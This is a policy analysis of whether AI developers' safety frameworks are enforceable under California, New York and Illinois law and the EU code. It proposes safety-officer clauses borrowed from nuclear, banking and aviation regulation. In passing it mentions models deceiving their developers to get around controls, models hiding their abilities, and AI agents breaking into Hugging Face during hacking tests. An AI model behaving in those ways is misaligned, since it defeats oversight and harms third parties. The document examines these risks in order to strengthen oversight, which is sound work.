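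All three states require Tolland to publish a report summarizing its risk assessments with each new model. If nobody runs the tests, Tolland can either admit that there were no assessments, which would give the states evidence that it broke its promise, or copy last year's wording, which would add a false statement to the broken promise. If each state counted two violations and imposed the maximum fine, Tolland would owe $2 million in California and $4 million each in New York and Illinois. The $10 million total is 0.5% of its revenue. The maximum EU fine would be about $60 million.

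Whether any of this happens depends on who finds out.

**Incident reports** would probably not reveal the gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Such an incident generally requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Closing a team or releasing an untested model doesn't qualify. Even the break-in at Hugging Face, in which nobody is known to have been hurt, doesn't clearly fit the definition.

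Employees are the most likely source of information in the first months. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, when they report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response to a report. Illinois has similar rules. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on general employment law.

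A reorganization can weaken this protection for the people who know most. Tolland's 12 testers were clearly covered employees in February. By April they were working on products, and the company could argue that they no longer qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect them from retaliation if they reported a violation, but they might lose access to the anonymous internal channel.

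SB 53's special protection applies only to concerns raised with listed recipients. Journalists and outside testers are not on the list, so the protection would not cover a researcher who took a concern only to an evaluator such as METR.

Auditors in Illinois would probably find the gap at the next yearly audit, when they ask who ran the tests. That could be many months after the release.

The AI Office might notice sooner. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it normally has to give the office a Model Report containing its test results and a description of the resources available to its internal evaluation teams. Tolland no longer has such a team, so it would have to leave the description blank or give a false one.

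### Complaints and lawsuits so far

The first public accusation that a company had broken its own framework in violation of SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. In the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

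The dispute concerned safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that Midas read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model rated High for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when that capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to act independently for long periods. It said proxy tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, showed that the model lacked such autonomy, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

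OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Midas argued that OpenAI should have clarified any doubtful rule before releasing the model.

Midas has the stronger argument about timing. A company that explains a rule in the same document that announces its decision has interpreted the rule already knowing the outcome. If the explanation changed what the framework required, OpenAI should also have published an amended framework with its reasons within 30 days. Whether it did change the requirement depends on the framework's original meaning, so the complaint is hard to resolve without access to OpenAI's internal discussions. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

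The break-in at Hugging Face drew a much stronger official response. On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They cited possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws and told the company to stop its tests of advanced hacking until it could show the tests were under control. They also asked it to preserve records about its safety procedures and employees' concerns, and to make sure nobody suffered for reporting wrongdoing. None of the fifteen states has a framework law like California's, so the attorneys general had to rely on more general laws.

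Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked OpenAI at what level it had classified the models under the framework, on what date and "by whom", and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test. In a follow-up letter, he complained that OpenAI had not answered. A framework that named the people responsible would largely settle these questions in advance.

California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on November 16 in San Francisco. In the office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without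 adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026) and accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The state still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI's chief scientist had said in the summer that the company underestimated its model, which is an admission of misjudgment but not of deception.

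A nuisance claim doesn't depend on what a company promised, so the state can bring one even against a developer with a vague framework or none. A ruling on nuisance would show little about whether frameworks bind. A ruling under SB 53 that OpenAI had failed to comply with its own framework would settle much more, including how specific a promise has to be before a court will enforce it.

### Does liability make frameworks vaguer?

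If a state can punish a company for breaking a specific promise but not for making a weak one, a cautious lawyer will recommend the weak one. Tolland would have been safer writing "we may evaluate models as appropriate". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made the related point that SB 53 sets a low floor because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

Some evidence supports this worry. In June 2026, xAI replaced numerical limits on its models' behavior with a promise to keep risk "acceptable", in a text that had adopted much of the European code's vocabulary. Ambiguous wording gave OpenAI a defense in February that a clearer sentence would have removed. OpenAI's governance framework, written to meet the new laws, assigns hardly any tasks to a particular department.

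But OpenAI removed its teams' names from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after the law took effect, but it gave competition as its main reason, and its framework still describes its officer's powers in detail. Companies have commercial reasons to prefer flexible promises with or without a law, and a few rewritten frameworks can't show how much liability adds to those reasons.

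The objection is strongest against SB 53, which leaves most of the framework's content to the company. New York requires detail, so a vague framework may itself violate the law, although nobody will know how strictly the state reads that requirement until after January. In Illinois, an auditor who can't tell who is responsible must still assess the company's controls and can describe the problem in a public report. The European code goes furthest, since a signatory must describe who holds each responsibility and make any risk tiers it uses measurable.

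Companies are more likely to keep two documents, a detailed voluntary one for the public and a thinner one for regulators, than to respond with vagueness alone. Anthropic and OpenAI already separate the two. A company could then claim that its detailed promises were never legally binding.

SB 53 may not let companies keep their voluntary frameworks outside the law. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", whatever the company calls them, and both companies' voluntary documents seem to fit. When Midas accused OpenAI of breaking the Preparedness Framework, the company disputed what the framework meant but, in the replies that Nolan reported, did not argue that the law excluded the document. The governance framework did not exist then, so OpenAI could try that argument against a similar complaint today,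 but it would have to explain why it still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

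## Writing assignments that survive a reorganization

A company that wants its safety promises to survive a reorganization can borrow much of the wording from existing rules for British nuclear sites, British banks and American airlines. These rules cover who holds certain safety-related jobs and what happens when those jobs change. The nuclear rules go furthest because they require organizational change control, which means assessing a reorganization's effect on safety before carrying it out.

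### British nuclear sites: assess the change first

Anyone who runs a nuclear site in Britain needs a license with a standard set of conditions. Under Licence Condition 36, the operator must have enough money and people to run the site safely, and must control "any change to its organisational structure or resources which may affect safety". The text is in *LC 36*, a guide that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published for its inspectors in April 2026.

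Operators start from a document called the nuclear baseline, which ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* describes as the way an operator shows that its structure, staffing and skills are sufficient to manage nuclear safety. The baseline covers every post or role that could affect safety, even indirectly. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) defines a post as a position on an organization chart and a role as a specific activity or responsibility. One post can include several roles, so an operator that checks only its chart could keep every post and still lose a role.

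An operator planning a change first grades it by how much it could harm safety without any precautions. For example, if a site wants to move its only two specialists in preventing accidental chain reactions to an office 200 miles away, with a phone line for urgent questions, it has to grade the move as if the phone line did not exist. The grade determines how much analysis and independent challenge the plan needs before it proceeds. The operator then monitors the change while making it and reviews it afterwards.

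For some changes, the operator must also send ONR its written justification. ONR can order the operator to halt any change to its structure or resources, and the operator may not resume the change without ONR's consent.

ONR warns inspectors about "salami slicing", in which a company makes a large change through a series of small proposals. This can do harm even when it is unintentional. An inspector who applied the same idea to OpenAI would review the closing of three safety teams and the splitting of a fourth, between May 2024 and July 2026, as a single sequence.

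The condition also covers decisions at headquarters and changes to board membership. Inspectors also follow up when a site looks short of money and another company, such as its parent, controls the budget. A similar rule for AI developers would have covered SpaceX's decisions about xAI's safety staff.

### British finance: a written statement for each senior manager

The Senior Managers Regime began with British banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and now covers most regulated financial firms. Two regulators run it, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. They define a set of senior jobs, and a firm needs their approval before appointing anyone to one.

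Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for. Banks and the largest other firms also keep a responsibilities map that shows how the statements fit together, so a reader can spot any subject nobody is responsible for. The regulators list certain responsibilities that a firm must assign to a senior manager. If the firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulators can penalize that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

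The larger firms must also take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information the job requires. They usually do this through a handover note from the predecessor, which should include opinions about what needs attention as well as facts.

The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) loosened the limit on temporary cover. An unapproved person used to be able to stand in for a senior manager for 12 weeks, by the end of which the firm needed approval for someone. Since April 2026, the firm has had 12 weeks to apply, and the stand-in may continue until the regulators decide. They have three months to do so, so cover could last nearly six months. Most cases will be quicker, because the FCA decided 94.7% of recent applications within two months.

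Firms may now also wait up to six months before sending the regulators a revised statement of responsibilities, and they need to send only the latest version. If nobody held a duty from March to May, the regulators might receive no document showing the gap. Firms must still keep the earlier versions, so an investigator could find the gap later.

### American airlines: ten days to report a vacancy

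US aviation rules specify which management posts an operator must fill. eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*, from the online edition of federal regulations, requires airlines to fill five posts with qualified full-time staff: director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector. eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 135 of this chapter* requires smaller operators, such as charter companies, to fill only three: director of operations, chief pilot and director of maintenance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve fewer or different posts if the company shows that it can operate with the highest degree of safety without the standard ones.

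The company must set out the duties and authority of each post in its manual, along with the holder's name. It has ten days to tell the FAA about a new holder or a vacancy.

The regulations do not limit how long a post may stay empty. In *Management Vacancies Under Sections 119.65 and 119.69* (2012), guidance for inspectors that expired the following year, the FAA said that a vacancy should last only a reasonable time, typically 10 to 60 days, and that the airline should explain how it planned to fill the post. The FAA could accept a candidate with comparable experience instead of the usual kind, but not one without the required pilot or mechanic certificates.

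### Six parts of a durable assignment

Between them, the three regimes supply six parts, though none has a strong version of all six:

| Part | Nuclear sites | Finance | Airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named post | The operator lists the posts that affect safety | The regulators define the senior jobs | Five posts, or three for small operators |
| Minimum mandate | Skills and roles in the baseline | Statement of responsibilities | Duties and authority in the manual |
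| Vacancy rule | Succession plans, with no fixed limit | 12 weeks to apply for approval | No fixed limit |
| Written handover | No set document | Information for the new manager | None |
| Review before a change | Yes, with a power to halt it | The regulators review the person, but not the reorganization | Only if the company wants to drop or replace a required post |
| Notice to an outsider | ONR, for some changes | Regulators, within six months | FAA, within ten days |

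A typical clause in a safety framework has only the first part. It might read: "We will maintain the position of Safety Officer, who is responsible for implementing this policy." Anthropic's clause on its Responsible Scaling Officer is better than that because it adds six duties, but it has no vacancy deadline or handover. With all six parts, the typical clause would read:

1. We will keep the full-time post of Safety Officer filled and publish the holder's name. The Officer will not also run research or product development.
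2. The Officer may see every test result, refuse any release and report directly to the board's safety committee. Only the board may remove the Officer, and it will record its reasons. The Officer will keep a register with the name of one current employee beside each duty in this policy, and will check it on the first day of every quarter.
3. The board will choose a deputy in advance. If the post falls vacant, the deputy will take over the same day with all the Officer's powers. If we have not appointed a new Officer after 12 weeks, we will release no new frontier model until we do.
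4. A departing Officer will write a note for the successor about open risks, unfinished decisions and disagreements with management. If the Officer cannot, the deputy will write it within ten working days.
5. At least 30 days before we merge, split, close or move a team that carries out a duty in this policy, or change whom the Officer reports to, we will write down who holds each affected duty and who will hold it afterwards. We will also record whether that person has the skills and time. The Officer will grade the change, and the safety committee may raise the grade. A major change needs the committee's approval. We will grade related changes within six months as one change.
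6. Within ten days, we will publish every vacancy, new appointment and major change, and report it to our outside auditor.

The 12 weeks come from finance and the ten days from aviation, but the ban on releases after 12 weeks comes from none of the three regimes. Without the ban, a company would lose nothing by missing the deadline, and a chief executive who dislikes having a Safety Officer could take a year to replace one who leaves.

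The register serves the same purpose as the nuclear baseline and is the part a company could adopt most easily. The company could keep every name except the Officer's private while still letting directors and auditors see them. The rule against running research or product development resembles the European code's standard for the executive who monitors risk.

### One reorganization under both clauses

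Suppose a developer called Danbury has a framework with 12 duties. The evaluation team holds six, the safeguards team two, the security team one and the Safety Officer three. On March 1, 2027, the chief executive decides to close the evaluation team and move the safeguards team into the product department, both effective April 1.

Under the typical clause, Danbury can make this change immediately. The chief executive's memo moves the test designers to the research department and gives that department three of the evaluation team's duties: designing the tests, running them and writing the risk report. It omits the other three duties because no single person on the team did them full-time. On April 16 the Safety Officer resigns and leaves the same day. Danbury advertises the job, which arguably counts as maintaining the position, and releases a new model on June 15, before the next Officer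 starts on September 1.

The plan triggers a review under the six-part clause. The Officer lists the duties, finds that the plan leaves three of them unassigned, and classifies the change as major. The chief executive assigns forecasting and the search for unlisted dangers to two people in research, and outside testing to the legal department. The safety committee approves the plan on April 8, and it takes effect on April 12, 11 days later than the chief executive wanted.

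When the Officer resigns on April 16, the deputy takes over that day and receives the handover note ten working days later. Danbury publishes the vacancy by April 26. If it has not appointed a new Officer by July 9, it must stop releasing models.

In May, however, the researcher who looks for unlisted dangers leaves for another company. The vacancy rule covers only the Officer, so nobody notices. On June 15, the day of the release, the two versions compare like this:

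| Duty | Holder in February | Typical clause, June 15 | Six-part clause, June 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing dangerous-capability tests | Evaluation team | Research | Research |
| Running the tests | Evaluation team | Research | Research |
| Writing the risk report | Evaluation team | Research | Research |
| Forecasting when models will become dangerous | Evaluation team | Nobody | Research |
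| Looking for unlisted dangers | Evaluation team | Nobody | Nobody |
| Arranging outside tests | Evaluation team | Nobody | Legal |
| Checking safeguards | Safeguards team | Product | Product |
| Monitoring misuse | Safeguards team | Product | Product |
| Protecting model weights | Security team | Security team | Security team |
| Approving releases | Safety Officer | Nobody | Deputy |
| Investigating reports from staff | Safety Officer | Nobody | Deputy |
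| Reviewing the framework each year | Safety Officer | Nobody | Deputy |
| **Unassigned duties** | **0** | **6** | **1** |

The deputy would find the last gap when checking the register on July 1, about two weeks after the release. Danbury could have caught it in time by also requiring a check before each release, which would add half a sentence to the clause.

The table records whether a current employee has the job, because that determines whether anyone does the work in June. A lawyer might count the typical clause differently. Since the Officer is responsible for implementing the whole policy, all 12 duties arguably have no owner from April 16 until September 1.

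The typical clause did not cause the six gaps, and a careful chief executive could have avoided all of them without any rule. But the three gaps left by the evaluation team could easily remain after the vacancy is filled. A new Officer who arrives in September without a handover note or register would have to compare the framework with the work of several departments to find them. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where five of the Preparedness team's original duties have no publicly known owner.

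### Whether these rules work, and what they cost

The best evidence comes from finance, and it is mostly opinion. In a 2020 PRA review, a large majority of surveyed firms said the regime had improved behavior, though firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator so. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) drew on ten years of experience and 58 consultation responses, many from firms that bear the costs. The government decided to keep individual accountability but concluded that several of the detailed legal requirements did not further improve governance or conduct.

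Enforcement provides some stronger evidence. In 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to supervise the supplier behind a 2018 computer migration that locked many customers out of their accounts. The regulator could hold him responsible after he left the job because the bank had assigned him that duty. But the fine came five years after the failure and could not undo it.

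The main complaint about the regime is its cost. In October 2026, the two regulators proposed changes that the FCA expects to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what they spend on compliance (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). That implies firms currently spend roughly £434 million a year.

The proposals would end formal certification for about 139,000 employees below senior level, whom firms must now assess every year as fit for their jobs. Several respondents to HM Treasury called the certificate a formality. Senior managers would remain individually accountable. An AI developer could copy the accountability rule without the certification, since a framework needs one officer and a register of about a dozen names.

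The regulators also want to let firms fill some senior jobs by giving notice instead of seeking approval first. The FCA concedes that it would then have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that lawyers share the concern. Oversight of AI developers is already weaker, since no regulator approves their safety officers. The six-part clause also relies on notice, because a two-month approval process would leave a temporary officer in the job for most of a release cycle.

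At an AI developer with one safety officer, a new reporting line can determine whether the chief executive ever hears an objection. Firms told HM Treasury that it was disproportionate to update a statement of responsibilities for temporary cover or a new reporting line. That may be right for a bank with dozens of statements, but it is a poor guide for such a developer.

The nuclear evidence is thinner. The Safety Directors Forum's Organisational Capability Working Group, a British nuclear industry group, considers a lack of organizational capability a common theme in major accidents, citing Bhopal and Fukushima. At Bhopal, the Indian pesticide plant where a gas leak killed thousands in 1984, managers had cut the crew of the unit that leaked. Such cases are good evidence that staffing changes can contribute to disasters, but they don't show that Licence Condition 36 prevents them, and serious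 nuclear accidents are too rare for a before-and-after comparison. The rule takes work to follow, and the industry's guide to it, the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), is 81 pages long.

The airline posts are weak evidence for the same reason. American airlines are very safe, but they also follow thousands of other rules, so nobody can tell how much of their safety record comes from having a director of safety.

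The case for copying these regimes therefore rests more on how little delay and work a narrow version requires than on proof that they prevent accidents. In the Danbury example, the chief executive waited 11 extra days, and a few people spent some hours on a list and a meeting.

### Do AI companies change too fast?

A nuclear plant may keep much the same structure for years, whereas OpenAI put its safety organization under a research lead twice in less than two years. A 30-day wait could seem unworkable at a company that released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model.

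Nuclear regulators have also dealt with fast-changing organizations. A company building its first plant hires constantly and keeps redrawing its structure. ONR allows such companies a lighter process that matches the stage of the project, but expects them to have used it for a while before they normally get their license. ONR's *NNB GenCo Licence Condition 36* (2012) assesses the arrangements of the company licensed to build two reactors at Hinkley Point C. For a large program of changes, ONR describes an overarching proposal that sets out the whole plan and its combined risks, with shorter proposals for each step. An AI developer that expects to reorganize four times in a year could do one thorough review in January and a brief one for each reorganization.

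Grading also keeps most changes out of the process. If Danbury moves one tester to another desk, the Officer can grade the change as minor in an afternoon.

The objection is strongest in an emergency. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, a company may need to move 50 engineers to security overnight, and a rule that made it wait would do harm. The clause should let the company make such a change immediately and require a review within ten days. The Officer should decide what counts as an emergency, because a chief executive who wants to move quickly might call every reorganization one.

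Frequent reorganizations are also a reason to review changes. Each one can leave a duty unassigned, and the more often people move, the less likely anyone is to remember who had that duty two reorganizations ago.

A regulator's power to halt a reorganization would be harder to justify for AI than for nuclear sites. ONR has inspectors who know the sites and the jobs, and no AI regulator yet has comparable knowledge of how developers organize their safety work. An official who halted the wrong change could leave a company with a structure that everyone in it knew was failing. For now, the board's safety committee is better placed to hold that power.

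### Can a fixed post become an empty title?

A company can meet a rule that requires a post by appointing someone with a title but no influence, and it could then truthfully report that it had filled the job. Roughly the same thing happened with the certificates in British finance.

ONR tells its inspectors that "the mere occupation of posts is not sufficient", so they check whether the people in baseline posts can realistically do the work. They watch for persistent staff shortages, long spells with an underqualified person in a post, and repeated delays to safety work. An auditor of an AI developer could check the same things by asking the Officer for the last three test reports they questioned and what happened next. If the Officer has never questioned one, the auditor should find out whether the reports are excellent or the post is weak.

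The mandate in part 2 helps the auditor compare what the Officer is supposed to do with what happens in practice. If the Officer has a written right to see every test result but learned about the last model from a press release, the Officer is clearly not doing the job described. Without that written right, the company could reply that it had never promised the Officer more access.

The clause can make the job more attractive to someone who would refuse a bad release, because that person knows in advance that only the board can remove them, but it cannot make a timid person brave.

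### What if the officer is captured?

An officer who works beside the people building the models, and whose shares gain value with every successful release, may come to see risks as those people do. Putting more power in one post makes this worse. Some respondents to HM Treasury had a related fear about finance, that firms under pressure from group headquarters would appoint unsuitable people if regulators stopped approving candidates in advance.

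The six-part clause deals with this partly by dividing authority. The Officer grades a reorganization, but the safety committee can raise the grade, so an Officer who calls every change minor can't keep the committee out. The outside auditor also receives the notices and can ask about a change directly.

Staff also need someone other than the Officer to report to. At Danbury the Officer investigates staff reports, and the six-part clause provides no alternative. A company adopting the clause should add one, as Anthropic has done in its policy.

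Inspections offer another check. ONR's guide lists four groups to question: the board, the executive who owns the arrangements, the managers and the workforce. If Danbury's Officer says the tests on the latest model were thorough, the auditor can ask the people who ran them how many days they had.

The committee can also be captured, especially if most of its members sit on the company's other boards. A second officer would add little protection if the same chief executive chose both. Someone outside the company has to be able to see patterns, such as Danbury having had three Safety Officers in two years, each of whom left within a month of a major release. Part 6 makes those dates public.
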